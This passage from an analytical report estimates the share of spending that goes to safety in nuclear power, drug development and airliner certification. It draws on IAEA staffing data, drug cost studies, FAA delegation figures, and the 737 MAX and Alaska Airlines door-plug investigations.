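The median one-reactor plant has as many security staff as maintenance workers, so whether security counts as safety affects the safety share more than any other choice. There is a good case for including guards, because they protect the reactor from sabotage, which could release as much radioactive material as an accident. The first three rows come to 23% of staff at a one-reactor plant and 20% at a two-reactor plant with security included, and 7% at both without it. A second reactor needs few extra guards but many more operators and maintenance workers, so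 counting security gives a larger plant a lower safety share even if it is no less safe.

Adding quality assurance and inspection gives an assurance count of 21–26% with security and 9% without. Training is in neither count because it makes a plant safer rather than producing evidence that it is safe. Including it would raise the share with security to 26–30%. The groups also leave out a good deal of safety work done by people with other job titles. For example, plant engineers, whom the IAEA lists separately from quality assurance, review tests of repaired equipment and check the containment for leaks.

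The IAEA warns against using its numbers as targets, since the sample covers only about 15% of the world's reactors and individual plants can differ greatly from the median. The totals are also sums of 43 separate medians, so they may not match any real plant. But they are in line with other data. World Nuclear News' *Staffing levels steady at US plants* reports a consultancy's average of 0.58 staff per megawatt at American two-reactor plants. At that rate, the IAEA's 1,012 people would run two reactors of about 870 megawatts each, which is a normal size.

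Staff costs are about half of an American nuclear plant's non-fuel operating costs, according to POWER Magazine's *Benchmarking Nuclear Plant Staffing*. If safety staff earn the same as everyone else, wages for those in the narrow count are about 10–12% of those costs if security staff are included and 3–4% if they are not. These figures exclude non-wage spending such as NRC fees.

Staff size is a poor guide to how well a plant runs. American plants had 1,500 or more workers per reactor at their peak in the 1970s and 1980s, yet through much of the 1980s they produced about 60% of the electricity they could have. By 2008 they had far fewer workers and produced about 90%. POWER Magazine raises the possibility that owners had cut too far, because reports of worker fatigue had increased since 2000. New NRC guidance on working hours and days off took effect in 2009.

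### American reforms since 2024

The US government has since set out to reduce the cost of nuclear regulation. Congress passed the ADVANCE Act in 2024, partly to speed up licensing. In May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which required the NRC to reform itself and set deadlines for its licensing decisions.

The NRC is rewriting most of its rules as a result. *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* (Patel, 2026) describes a 553-page licensing proposal that may be the most consequential in a generation. By early September 2026, the NRC had proposed nearly all the rules the order called for, according to *NIA Statement on Eight Nuclear Regulatory Commission Proposed Rules* (Nuclear Innovation Alliance, 2026). *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (gHale, 2026) reports that one proposal would remove outdated requirements and base more decisions on estimates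 of risk. It would apply to existing plants as well as new ones, so it could reduce operating costs too.

The NRC has completed its first major change to reactor rules under the order, according to the agency's account in Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026). The rule lets companies support a licence application with test data from demonstration reactors run by the Department of Energy or the Department of War. Applicants must still meet the NRC's requirements and identify any difference in design, site or hazards that could affect safety.

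The Energy Department promotes new reactors, so relying on its evidence risks the same conflict of interest that damaged the Atomic Energy Commission. The rule is safe only if the NRC checks the department's evidence as thoroughly as it would check a company's, and the deadlines give the NRC a reason to be less thorough.

Another rule narrows the work of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, the outside experts who criticised the Atomic Energy Commission's research budget in 1969. Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026) reports that they will concentrate on safety-significant issues, including "truly novel or noteworthy" technologies. The committee's chairman supports the change. Specialists' time is scarce, and there is little point in having them review the same reactor design repeatedly. But serious accidents can also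 happen in ordinary types of reactor, as one did at Three Mile Island.

A third rule saves time. Opponents of a licence can demand a hearing, and Newsroom America reports that the NRC now aims to finish most hearings in about a year and the simplest in about six months. How much money that saves depends on when the hearing takes place. Cohen put the cost of delaying a plant's completion at more than $1 million a day, because by then the owner has borrowed most of the money. Delays before construction starts cost much less. Faster licensing would also do little about slow concrete work at the site, which was a large part of the problem at Vogtle and VC Summer.

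### A rough safety share for nuclear power

All the figures below are estimates from the data above. They cover different totals and can't be added together.

| Divided by | Narrow count | Assurance count | Full count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construction cost | no figure | 10–30% | 25–65% |
| Plant staff, without security | 7% | 9% | no figure |
| Plant staff, with security | 20–23% | 21–26% | no figure |
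| Capital spending at running plants | no figure | no figure | 19–32% |

The assurance count for construction compares nuclear plants with coal plants, which are large power stations without nuclear safety requirements. Engineers, supervisors and other professionals cost about $150 per kilowatt more at the best-built nuclear plants than at a coal plant, a difference equal to 11% of the nuclear plants' cost. At the median nuclear plant, the difference was about $680 per kilowatt, or 31% of the plant's cost. The estimate may be too high because some of this money paid for design work unrelated to safety, but it also excludes the testing that manufacturers do before they deliver parts. The Institute for Progress cites an estimate that quality control makes up 23% of the cost of a nuclear plant's concrete and 41% of the cost of its structural steel, so a figure between 11% and 31% is at least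 plausible.

The full count is less certain. The low estimate starts from the best-built plants' 11% and adds the materials that new rules required during the 1970s. Those rules accounted for between a fifth and a third of the steel, concrete, piping and cable in a late-1970s plant. Materials were half the cost of a best-built plant, so applying that share to all materials adds 11–17% and brings the total to about a quarter. This estimate leaves out the containment buildings and emergency cooling systems that plants had before those rules.

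The high end comes from a 1980 study, also cited by the Institute for Progress, which found that regulation between the late 1960s and mid-1970s raised the cost of a plant by 176%. If the whole increase counts as safety spending, safety makes up 64% of the new cost. But the increase includes rework and delay, and much of that money did not improve safety.

The last row uses regulatory projects as a proxy for the full count. It leaves out routine replacement of safety equipment and includes any regulatory work that has little to do with safety. None of the rows includes government research or the cost of accident insurance, which is lower because the law caps liability.

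The top of the assurance range is for the median plant and the bottom is for the best-built plants, although both bought much the same equipment. A nuclear builder could therefore report a safety share nearly three times a competitor's because its engineers and supervisors spent longer on the same work.

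## Cost studies of drug trials and safety monitoring

Nuclear builders spend much of their safety money on engineers, steel and concrete, while drug companies spend most of theirs on tests because a medicine can't have a backup system. A medicine's safety depends mainly on its molecule, its dose and who takes it, and companies assess it by testing the medicine on cells, then animals, then people. The trials in people also have to show that the medicine works, so anyone calculating the share spent on safety has to decide how much of each trial's cost to count.

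### The path of a new drug

The regulator is the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in the United States and the European Medicines Agency (EMA) in the European Union. *Costs of Drug Development and Research and Development Intensity in the US* (Sertkaya, Beleche and colleagues, 2024) compiled the average trial sizes used here.

| Stage | What happens | Main question |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory and animal tests | Researchers look for toxic effects and a safe starting dose | Safety |
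| Phase 1 | About 50 people take the drug, often healthy volunteers | Safety |
| Phase 2 | About 235 patients take part in each trial | Dose, side effects and early signs of effectiveness |
| Phase 3 | About 630 patients take part in each trial, usually with a comparison group | Effectiveness, and the commoner side effects |
| Review | The regulator examines the evidence | Both |
| Phase 4 | The company runs further trials once the drug is on sale | New uses, and safety questions left open at approval |
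| Pharmacovigilance | The company collects and analyses reports of harm | Safety |

Companies typically run two or three trials in each phase. In Sertkaya and colleagues' model, 8.5% of the candidates that start laboratory and animal testing reach the market.

### How American law created the tests

In 1937 an American company sold sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug, dissolved in a poisonous solvent. More than 100 people died, many of them children. No law had required the company to check whether the mixture was toxic. The next year Congress required companies to give the FDA evidence that a new drug was safe, though not that it worked, before they sold it.

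Congress added that requirement in 1962, after thalidomide, a sedative, had caused severe birth defects in about 10,000 babies, mostly in Europe. The 1938 law had protected most Americans, because an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, thought the evidence of the drug's safety was too weak and kept it off the market. The 1962 amendments nevertheless went well beyond safety, requiring companies to prove effectiveness in well-controlled trials. Companies also had to wait for the FDA's approval, whereas before they could sell a new drug if the agency didn't object in time.

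The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1973 that the amendments had cost patients more than they saved. The number of new drugs had fallen from about 40 a year to about 16. Peltzman used the size of the drug market to predict how many would have appeared under the old law, attributed the shortfall to the amendments, and estimated what the missing drugs would have been worth to patients. He then subtracted the money patients saved by no longer buying drugs that didn't work, which he thought was small. He estimated that the net loss was equivalent to a 5–10% tax on prescription drugs.

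Peltzman's critics replied that the number of new drugs had already begun to fall before 1962, and that many of the missing ones might have been worthless. When the FDA reviewed about 3,400 products it had approved between 1938 and 1962, it found about 1,050 ineffective. Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas estimated in 1978 that research productivity fell about sixfold in the United States during the 1960s, but also about threefold in Britain, which did not yet require proof of effectiveness. The amendments therefore probably kept some useful drugs from patients, though fewer than Peltzman's method implies. His calculations also give little weight to the disasters that better trials might prevent, which are hard to value because they are so rare.

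### What the main cost studies found

The best-known estimate of the cost of developing a new drug comes from DiMasi, Grabowski and Hansen (2016), in *Innovation in the pharmaceutical industry*. Ten multinational companies gave them confidential costs for 106 randomly chosen drug candidates that had entered human trials between 1995 and 2007. Trials cost an average of $114 million per candidate, after allowing for those that dropped out partway. Since 11.8% of candidates reached the market, trials cost $114 million ÷ 0.118, or $965 million, per approved drug. Discovery and laboratory work added $430 million, an estimate based on the companies' overall budgets, for a total of $1,395 million in cash.

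They then added the cost of capital, the return investors give up while their money is tied up in research. At 10.5% a year after inflation, this raised the total to $2,558 million.

Outsiders cannot check these data. Drug companies partly fund the Tufts University centre that ran the study, though the study itself had no outside funding. According to LSE's *Average cost of developing a new drug*, most earlier estimates also relied on confidential data that companies gave to researchers with financial ties to the industry.

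A London School of Economics study led by Olivier Wouters estimated the cost of developing a new drug from companies' public financial filings. His team found usable figures for 63 of the 355 new drugs that the FDA approved between 2009 and 2018, mainly from smaller companies. Using published success rates to account for failures and a 10.5% cost of capital, they estimated a median cost of $985 million per drug and a mean of $1,336 million. Some companies began reporting a drug's costs only when human trials were about to start, so the filings are a poor guide to how much of the money went on trials.

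Sertkaya and colleagues estimated trial costs by multiplying the cost per patient by the number of patients and the number of trials, taking the costs from databases of thousands of trial contracts. They estimated that a drug that reaches approval needs $117 million of trials, compared with $339 million in DiMasi and colleagues' data. Sertkaya and colleagues suspect that their figure is somewhat low because their data miss some early and foreign trials.

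PhRMA (2022), a yearly survey by the trade association for large drug companies in the United States, put its members' R&D spending at $102.3 billion in 2021. Trials before approval (phases 1 to 3) took 49% of this, laboratory and animal work 15%, phase 4 trials 13% and regulatory approval 5%. Companies did not classify the other 18%. If that money divides in the same way as the rest, trials before approval took 60%.

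| Study | Evidence | Cost per approved drug | Share spent on phases 1–3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiMasi and colleagues | Confidential data on 106 candidates | $1,395 million with failures; $2,558 million with capital too | 69%; 57% |
| Wouters's team | Public filings on 63 approved drugs | $985 million (median) with failures and capital | no reliable figure |
| Sertkaya and colleagues | Model built from trial contracts | $173 million; $516 million with failures; $879 million with capital too | 68%; 60.5%; 53% |
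| PhRMA | Members' spending in 2021, including failures | no figure | 49–60% |

Estimates of the cost per drug differ far more than estimates of the share spent on trials. In a literature review, *R&D Costs of New Medicines*, Simoens and Huys (2021) found costs from $944 million to $2,826 million per drug, with trials accounting for 50–58% in the few studies that gave a breakdown. The shares agree partly because Sertkaya and colleagues had no data on laboratory and animal costs and assumed the same ratio of these to trial costs that DiMasi and colleagues had found. Their results therefore can't confirm how spending divides between the laboratory and the clinic.

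Costs also differ greatly between drugs, which an average does not show. *Use of Clinical Trial Characteristics to Estimate Costs of New Drug Development* covers 38 drugs that the FDA approved in 2019. Including failed drugs and the cost of capital, the median cost was $708 million, but a few extremely expensive drugs raised the mean to $1,310 million.

### How failures and capital change the share

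Sertkaya and colleagues published enough of their inputs for a reader to follow the calculation. They first allow for failures:

*cost with failures = cost of the stage ÷ chance that a drug entering the stage reaches the market*

A drug in phase 2 has a 35.9% chance of reaching phase 3, then a 65.5% chance of reaching review, and then an 88.3% chance of approval. Its overall chance of approval is therefore 20.8%. Companies pay for nearly five drugs in phase 2 for each one that reaches the market, so the $21 million cost of phase 2 rises to $101 million per approved drug.

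They then add the cost of capital at 11% a year, assuming that a company spends the money evenly over the stage:

*multiplier = (e^(0.11a) − e^(0.11b)) ÷ (0.11 × (a − b))*

Here *a* and *b* are the number of years before approval at which the stage starts and ends. Laboratory and animal work runs from 9.8 to 7.2 years before approval, which gives a multiplier of 2.54. Phase 3 runs from 3.5 years to four months before approval, and its multiplier is only 1.24. The results, in millions of 2018 dollars, are:

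| Stage | One successful drug | With failures | With failures and capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory and animal tests | 12 | 139 | 353 |
| Phase 1 | 7 | 57 | 110 |
| Phase 2 | 21 | 101 | 164 |
| Phase 3 | 89 | 154 | 192 |
| FDA review | 3 | 24 | 25 |
| Phase 4 | 41 | 41 | 35 |
| Total | 173 | 516 | 879 |

The entry for FDA review looks wrong. Dividing the $2.6 million cost of review by 88.3% gives about $3 million, but the published shares imply $24 million. Correcting the entry would raise the trials' share in the middle column from 60.5% to about 63%.

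Phase 3 falls from 52% of the total in the first column to 22% in the last, while laboratory and animal work rises from 7% to 40%. Early work costs little per candidate, but companies do it on many candidates that fail, and they wait longest for a return on it. A higher interest rate also lowers the trials' share, from 66% at a rate of 3% to 52% at 15% in DiMasi and colleagues' data.

Critics such as Merrill Goozner and Marcia Angell object to counting the cost of capital at all. Angell argues that drug companies have to do research to stay in business, so they give nothing up by paying for it. DiMasi and colleagues reply that research is a risky investment like any other, and investors could have put their money elsewhere. That is a good reason to count capital when asking whether a drug's price covers its cost. But a safety share describes a budget, which includes spending on failed drugs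 but not the returns investors might have earned elsewhere. The middle column is therefore the best one to use for a safety share.

### Separating safety from effectiveness

Phase 3 is the most expensive stage in that column, and its main purpose is to show that the drug works. The number of patients depends largely on how hard the benefit is to detect. Phase 3 trials of heart drugs enrol an average of 1,151 patients, compared with 293 for cancer drugs. Only a few heart patients in a hundred may have a heart attack in a given year, so researchers need a large group to see whether a drug prevents heart attacks. Most advanced cancers get worse within months, so a smaller group is enough.

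Phase 3 also provides most of what a company knows about side effects before approval, and regulators rely on it for that. Under international guidelines, about 1,500 people should have taken a medicine before approval if it is intended for long-term use in conditions that are not life-threatening. An average programme in Sertkaya and colleagues' model enrols about 2,500 people in phases 1 to 3. If half of those in phases 2 and 3 are in comparison groups, about 1,300 take the drug. Trials might therefore still be fairly large if the law required only proof of safety, but they could omit many of the comparison groups and much of the measurement of benefit.

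A single trial of a drug's effectiveness is not especially expensive by the industry's standards. Moore, Zhang and Anderson (2018) found a median direct cost of $19 million per trial among the pivotal trials, which supply the FDA's main evidence of effectiveness, for 59 drugs approved in 2015 and 2016. Costs add up because companies run several trials for each drug and many drugs fail.

Neither the surveys nor the models divide a trial's cost between safety and effectiveness. A precise division may be impossible because the same work, such as taking a blood sample, serves both purposes, so any split of phase 2 and 3 costs is an assumption.

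### Monitoring medicines on sale

Trials are too small to reveal rare harms. Suppose 945 patients take a drug in phase 3, half of the 1,890 patients in an average programme, and the drug seriously injures one user in 1,000. The chance that none of the 945 suffers the injury is 0.999^945, or 39%. If the drug injures one user in 10,000, the chance is 91%. If a million people then took it, about 100 would be injured.

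Common harms can also go unproved for years, as happened with the painkiller Vioxx. Merck withdrew it in 2004, five years after approval, when a trial for a different use found that it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. Both are common in older people, so a doctor whose patient had a heart attack had little reason to suspect a painkiller. In 2007 Congress gave the FDA power to order safety studies and label changes after approval, and told it to build a system for searching medical records and insurance claims for signs of harm.

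The best available figure for company spending comes from just before the withdrawal. In *Spending on postapproval drug safety*, Ridley, Kramer and colleagues (2006) surveyed manufacturers and found that each company spent an average of $56 million on the safety of approved drugs in 2003, or 0.3% of sales. The twenty largest companies spent an estimated $800 million in total. PhRMA's members spent 16.5% of sales on R&D that year, so safety spending equaled about 2% of R&D spending.

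PhRMA and a US government health agency jointly funded the survey, according to Reuters Events' *Is more money the answer to improved drug safety monitoring?*. Companies had some reason to report a high figure, because the public was asking whether they did enough, but the result was still only 0.3% of sales.

Spending may well have risen since the 2007 law. If it had tripled as a share of sales, it would equal about 4% of R&D, based on 2021, when R&D was 21% of sales. More money would not necessarily make patients safer. Ridley thought companies and regulators should build complementary monitoring systems rather than simply spend more on the existing one. That system relied heavily on doctors to notice and report possible side effects, so hiring more staff to process the reports would not have solved the problem with Vioxx.

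The FDA had less to spend than the companies. Its entire drug centre had a budget of $518 million in fiscal 2006, 42% of it from fees that companies pay. The National Academies found widespread agreement that the resources for monitoring drugs already on the market were "especially inadequate".

Phase 4 spending is a poor substitute for pharmacovigilance spending. PhRMA defines phase 4 as any R&D after a drug goes on sale, including trials of new uses and new forms of the drug. This is why phase 4 accounted for 13% of its members' R&D in 2021, several times what Ridley and colleagues' survey suggests for safety alone. The two are easy to confuse, and *The Pharmaceutical Industry in Figures* (2026), from the European trade association EFPIA, labels the phase 4 share "Pharmacovigilance" when it reproduces PhRMA's latest survey.

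### A rough safety share for drug development

The estimates below use the $516 million that Sertkaya and colleagues calculate for an approved drug with failures included.

| Count | Share of R&D |
|---|---|
| Narrow count | about 2% |
| Assurance count, safety only | 19–39% |
| Assurance count, safety and effectiveness | 63–74% |

The narrow count is Ridley and colleagues' figure for monitoring drugs already on the market. It leaves out the staff who monitor safety during trials, and there is no good estimate for them.

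The safety-only assurance count adds the costs of animal testing, phase 1, and part of phases 2 and 3 to the cost of monitoring. *Comparing AI Labs and Pharmaceutical Companies* puts the cost of animal testing at $0.5–5 million. If that range covers all of a candidate's animal tests, they cost $6–59 million per approved drug, because about twelve candidates enter testing for each one that succeeds. Phase 1 adds $57 million. The count also includes 10–30% of the cost of phases 2 and 3, or $26–77 million, but this percentage is a guess. The total, including monitoring, is about $98–202 million.

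The last row counts all trials, whatever their purpose. The claim that 50–90% of drug R&D is safety and quality work is based on a count of this kind. Both assurance counts leave out phase 4 trials and regulatory review. They also leave out routine quality control in factories, which companies do not treat as R&D. A full count would mean little for a medicine, because chemists choose a less toxic molecule instead of adding a safety feature to a toxic one.

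The figures are much lower as a share of sales than as a share of R&D. At the 2021 ratio of R&D to sales, assurance spending comes to about 4–8% of sales when only safety is counted.

### Changes to testing in 2025 and 2026

Regulators have started to change which tests they expect. In 2025 the FDA published a roadmap for reducing animal testing. In September 2026 it issued a direct final rule, which normally takes effect without a separate proposal unless it draws serious objections (FDA, 2026). The rule makes clear that companies can use non-animal methods, where appropriate, to test a drug's safety before trying it in people. These methods typically include human cell cultures and computer models. Rise for Animals' *FDA Wants to Drop "Animal" from Its Rules. Let's Lock It In* (2026) explains that the rule replaces terms such as "animal tests" with "nonclinical tests", wording that Congress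 had already adopted in 2022.

Replacing animal tests will probably save only a modest amount directly. Even if companies stopped all animal testing and paid nothing for alternatives, they would save $6–59 million per approved drug on the estimate above, or 1–11% of its cost. The alternatives could save more if they predicted failures better than animal tests do, because phase 3 trials of drugs that never reach the market cost about $65 million for each drug that does.

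Companies may also have to keep running animal tests for some time. *Experts say FDA's plan to reduce animal testing is already seeing success*, published by RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, reports that the roadmap had an effect in its first year but that wider use and international agreement remain difficult. A company that sells its drugs worldwide saves nothing by skipping an animal test in the United States if another country still requires it. The FDA has also issued guidance on reducing animal tests for cancer drugs. RAPS's *Stakeholders call for flexibility in guidance aimed at reducing animal testing* reports that drug companies and laboratory-animal groups asked the agency to stay flexible about when other data are enough.

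A revised international guideline on running trials could matter more, because trials cost much more than animal tests. It has applied in the European Union since July 2025, and the FDA published its own version that September. It encourages companies to focus their checks on whatever could endanger patients or distort the results, instead of checking every entry in every patient's record. If this cut the cost of trials by a hypothetical 5%, a company would save about $16 million per approved drug. The company's assurance count would fall, even if patients were just as well protected.

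## Certification costs and safety staff in commercial aircraft

Test flights can establish only part of an aircraft's safety, because the failures that manufacturers most fear are too rare to appear in any affordable number of flights. Manufacturers therefore also rely on calculations, backup systems and engineers who check one another's work, whereas drug companies judge a medicine's safety mainly by giving it to people and observing the effects. The manufacturers' approach has a good record. A 2022 figure for jet airliners that the National Academies cite implies that a person could fly every day for about 25,000 years before having a fatal accident. The cost of this approach is much harder to establish, partly because many of the people who check designs for the regulator work for the manufacturer.

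### How an airliner gets its certificates

In the United States, a manufacturer first agrees with the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) which rules its new aircraft must meet. If the design has a feature that the existing rules don't cover, the FAA writes an extra rule for it, called a special condition. The manufacturer then writes a compliance plan, which sets out whether it will use analysis, inspection, a ground test or a flight test to show that the design meets each rule. In one ground test, engineers apply one and a half times the heaviest load they expect the wings to bear in service. In another, a full cabin of volunteers must get out within 90 seconds using half of the exits.

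If the design passes, the FAA issues a type certificate. The factory needs a production certificate, and each aircraft that leaves it needs an airworthiness certificate. Once airlines are flying the aircraft, the manufacturer must report serious faults, and the FAA can order repairs or ground the fleet.

A manufacturer that changes an existing aircraft can apply to amend the old certificate, which usually takes far less work than certifying a new design. Siemens, which sells engineering software to aircraft makers, reports that the original Boeing 787 took 4,645 hours of flight tests, while the longer 787-10 took about 900.

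### One failure in a billion hours

The FAA requires that a catastrophic failure, one that would probably destroy the aircraft, be "extremely improbable" and never result from a single fault. Its guidance gives a rough number for each level of severity:

| Effect of the failure | Highest acceptable probability per flight hour |
|---|---|
| Major (much more work for the crew, some discomfort or injury) | 1 in 100,000 |
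| Hazardous (a few deaths or serious injuries) | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic (loss of the aircraft) | 1 in a billion |

Regulators derived the one-in-a-billion limit from the accident record. Airliners once had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and faults in the aircraft's systems caused roughly a tenth of them, or one per 10 million hours. Regulators assumed that an aircraft has about 100 possible catastrophic failures, so they allowed each a hundredth of that rate, or one per billion hours.

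Few single components are anywhere near that reliable, so engineers install backups. Suppose a part fails once in 100,000 hours. The chance that two independent parts both fail in the same hour is 1 in 100,000 squared, or 1 in 10 billion, which is well within the target. But if 1% of failures have a cause that disables both parts, such as a shared power supply, the chance rises to about 1 in 10 million, which is 100 times too high. Besides the second part, manufacturers therefore pay for separate wiring and power supplies, and for analysis of whatever the backups have in common.

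Flight tests can't confirm that a failure happens less than once in a billion hours. To be 95% confident of that, engineers would need about three billion hours without a failure, which would take a fleet of 100 aircraft flying day and night more than 3,000 years. The evidence has to come from tests of components, calculations about how faults combine and, for software, strict control of how engineers write and check it.

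How engineers rate each failure determines much of the cost. If they rate a failure as major rather than catastrophic, the law allows it to be 10,000 times more likely, and the system may need no backup.

### What certification costs

No regulator, audit office or manufacturer appears to have published the share of an airliner's development cost that goes to certification and testing. Siemens puts the cost of certification at $1 million for the simplest aircraft, $25 million for a general aviation aircraft and $100 million or more for an airliner. It gives no source, and it markets its software as a way to cut testing.

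The Boeing 787 has the most useful public numbers. Its certification took eight years and more than 200,000 hours of FAA experts' time, equivalent to about 14 people working full-time throughout. At $100 an hour, that time would cost $20 million. Boeing spent far more. It had to treat its first three test aircraft as a research expense because it had modified them so heavily that nobody would buy them. That expense was about $2.7 billion in 2009, roughly 40% of the company's R&D spending that year.

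That 40% is not the share spent on safety, because the charge moved several years of building costs into one year and much of the money went on correcting mistakes in the 787's early production. Boeing also used the aircraft to test fuel consumption and other qualities that matter to airlines. But the three aircraft cost 27 times the Siemens figure of $100 million for certifying a whole airliner, so that figure can't include flight testing on a programme of this size.

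Small aircraft have better evidence. The final report of the FAA's *14 CFR Part 23 Reorganization Aviation Rulemaking Committee* (2011), which the committee delivered in 2013, puts the cost of developing a small aircraft at $1–3 million a month. It also estimates what several parts of the approval process cost the manufacturer:

| Item | Cost to the manufacturer |
|---|---|
| Delay from a special condition | $1–12 million |
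| Delay from an exemption or an alternative way of meeting a rule | $0.5–4.5 million |
| Waiting for the FAA to start work | $0.15–1 million |
| Approval in other countries | $0.5–2 million |
| Paperwork showing that each test article matches its design | $0.5–1.7 million a year |

If a programme lasts five years and incurs each of these costs once, they add up to about $5–28 million out of $60–180 million, or 8–15% of development cost. This excludes the tests and safety analysis themselves, so the assurance count must be higher. Siemens's figure of $25 million for a general aviation aircraft would be 14–42% of the same total, which is possible. Both ranges depend on the assumed five years, and the committee had an interest in high cost estimates, because many of its members came from manufacturers and its goal was "twice the safety at half the cost."

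The committee also argued that expensive certification can make flying more dangerous. The average small aircraft in the United States was 40 years old, and the cost of approval discouraged owners from fitting new safety equipment, such as instruments that warn of a stall. The FAA's guidance covered the risk that a new instrument might fail, but not the risk of flying without it. The FAA has since rewritten its rules for small aircraft along the lines the committee proposed. If the committee was right, a manufacturer could have a high safety share partly because of rules that kept useful equipment out of its aircraft.

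### Who checks the designs

The FAA's aviation safety organisation employed 7,477 people in January 2026, according to the FAA's *Aviation Safety Oversight and Certification Workforce Plan*. About 4,700 were inspectors or engineers, but most inspectors deal with airlines, repair shops and private flying. At the end of fiscal 2025, only 57 of the 2,847 inspectors below supervisor level (2%) oversaw the manufacture of large transport aircraft.

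Recruitment is a problem for the FAA, which hired 338 inspectors that year and lost 424. GAO, the audit office of Congress, warned in *Aviation Safety* (2020) that more than half of the FAA's safety inspectors and engineers would be eligible to retire by 2025, and that the agency did not regularly assess which skills it lacked. Many have evidently stayed on after becoming eligible, since safety-critical staff who retired in the last two years were 66 on average.

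The FAA has too few staff to check every drawing and test, so it authorises others to approve designs and issue certificates on its behalf. At the end of 2025 it had 1,889 individual designees for aircraft certification and 63 organisations with delegated authority. AVweb's *FAA Doesnt Do Most Aircraft Certification Work* cites a GAO estimate that manufacturers do more than 90% of certification work. At the time of the 737 MAX crashes, an FAA office of about 40 people oversaw the roughly 1,500 members of Boeing's delegated unit.

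The 1,500 people in the unit were about 1% of Boeing's workforce, but that share is a poor estimate of Boeing's narrow count. Many of them also had ordinary engineering jobs, and Boeing had other safety staff and thousands of quality inspectors outside the unit.

Delegation also means that a company's safety share can change even if the amount of checking stays the same. A manufacturer with 10,000 employees might have 300 safety staff and 200 people who approve designs for the FAA, which gives a narrow count of 5%. If the FAA took over the approvals and hired those 200 people to do them, the company's share would fall to 3.1%.

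Delegation makes sense because manufacturers' engineers know the aircraft best, and the FAA would struggle to hire enough specialists to replace them. But it is also risky, because the engineers' employer wants them to approve its work. In a 2016 internal Boeing survey, 39% of the delegated staff who responded reported possible undue pressure.

### The 737 MAX

The 737 MAX was the twelfth derivative of an aircraft that the FAA first certified in 1967. Its larger engines tended to push the nose up in some conditions, so Boeing added software called MCAS that automatically pushed the nose down. The aircraft had two sensors measuring the angle at which its wings met the air, but MCAS relied on only one at a time.

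In October 2018 a faulty sensor triggered MCAS more than 20 times on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta, while the pilots fought to keep the nose up. The aircraft crashed into the sea. An Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed in a similar way in March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people on board.

Boeing rated a mistaken MCAS activation in normal flight as major, not catastrophic. It assumed pilots would recognise the problem and correct it within about four seconds. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) describes a simulator test in which one of Boeing's own pilots took about ten seconds to respond, with a "catastrophic" result. If Boeing had rated the failure as catastrophic, the rules would have forbidden MCAS from relying on a single sensor.

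The committee's staff investigated for 18 months and received about 600,000 pages of records. They found that competition from Airbus's A320neo had put Boeing under great financial pressure. According to Plane & Pilot's *House Transportation Committee Slams Boeing And FAA In 737 Max Debacle*, this led to "extensive efforts to cut costs", keep to the schedule and avoid slowing the production line. AirInsight cites reduced testing hours for cockpit systems as an example. The committee listed cuts of 8,000 hours on the cockpit simulator, 3,000 on flight-test support and 2,000 on retesting electronics. At $100 an hour, these cuts would have saved about $1.3 million. In January 2020, Boeing expected the grounding of the MAX to cost it more than $18 billion.

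There is no proof that the missing hours would have exposed the fault. More analysis based on the same four-second assumption would have produced the same wrong answer. Using the second sensor would have cost little, since it was already on the aircraft.

A different financial incentive was probably more important. Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of about $1 million per aircraft if pilots needed simulator training before flying the MAX. Drawing attention to MCAS could have led the FAA to require that training. Boeing therefore had an incentive to play down a hazard, and no measure of its safety spending would have shown that incentive.

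The committee's Democratic staff wrote the report. They were highly critical of the FAA and did not examine programmes under similar pressure that had no crashes. Boeing and the FAA both maintained that the certification had complied with the rules, which the committee took as evidence that the regulatory system itself was flawed. AirInsight's *Whistleblower report critical of FAA oversight on Boeing* summarises a later whistleblower report from a Senate committee, which found that the FAA was often understaffed and that its oversight of Boeing's delegated unit had eroded.

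In reply to the House committee, Boeing said it had learned hard lessons and strengthened its safety culture, and that the redesigned MAX had undergone more than 375,000 hours of engineering and testing, and 1,300 test flights. When the FAA cleared the aircraft to fly again in November 2020, Boeing quoted its chief executive, David Calhoun, as saying that the accidents and their lessons had "reshaped our company".

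### Quality inspectors and the door plug

Meanwhile, in 2019 Boeing told its main union that it planned to cut about 900 quality inspectors from its factories over two years. It argued that better tools and more reliable processes made many second checks unnecessary, so mechanics could verify their own work. The union replied that Boeing was removing a layer of protection. Boeing's argument resembles the case in quality management for preventing defects rather than inspecting for them, and it is reasonable if the processes are reliable.

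On 5 January 2024, a panel covering an unused exit blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 shortly after take-off from Portland, Oregon. Nobody died. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the four bolts meant to hold this "door plug" in place had been missing since the aircraft left the factory. Boeing's workers had opened the plug so that staff from its supplier Spirit AeroSystems could repair rivets. Nobody recorded that the plug had been opened, so inspectors did not know to check it.

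The evidence that the cuts in inspectors were to blame for the accident is weak. Days after it, Boeing said it had 20% more quality inspectors in its commercial division than in 2019. More inspectors following the same paperwork would also have missed the bolts. The safety board found problems that a staffing ratio would not have revealed. It mainly blamed Boeing's failure to give factory workers adequate training, guidance and oversight, and it also criticised the FAA's audits and enforcement.

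### Oversight since the door-plug failure

The FAA grounded the affected aircraft, limited 737 production to 38 a month and audited Boeing and Spirit. At a 2024 U.S. Senate hearing, the committee chair cited news reports that the auditors had found 97 instances of products that did not meet FAA standards at Boeing and 21 at Spirit. The FAA also planned to increase its inspectors at the two companies from about 24 to 55.

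Boeing gave the FAA an improvement plan that included more training, simpler work instructions and closer monitoring of its suppliers. After the safety board announced its findings in 2025, the company said it regretted the accident and promised to keep working on safety and quality. The production limit probably cost Boeing far more than the training did, but no estimate of the share of spending that goes to safety includes lost sales.

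Adding inspectors did not by itself fix the FAA's oversight methods. In *FAA's Oversight Processes for Identifying and Resolving Boeing Production Issues* (2024), the DOT Office of Inspector General concluded that those processes were "not effective". The FAA has since revised its model for deciding which factories pose the most risk, especially when production is rising. In early 2026 it was still testing changes to its factory inspection procedures that it had drafted in response to the door-plug investigation.

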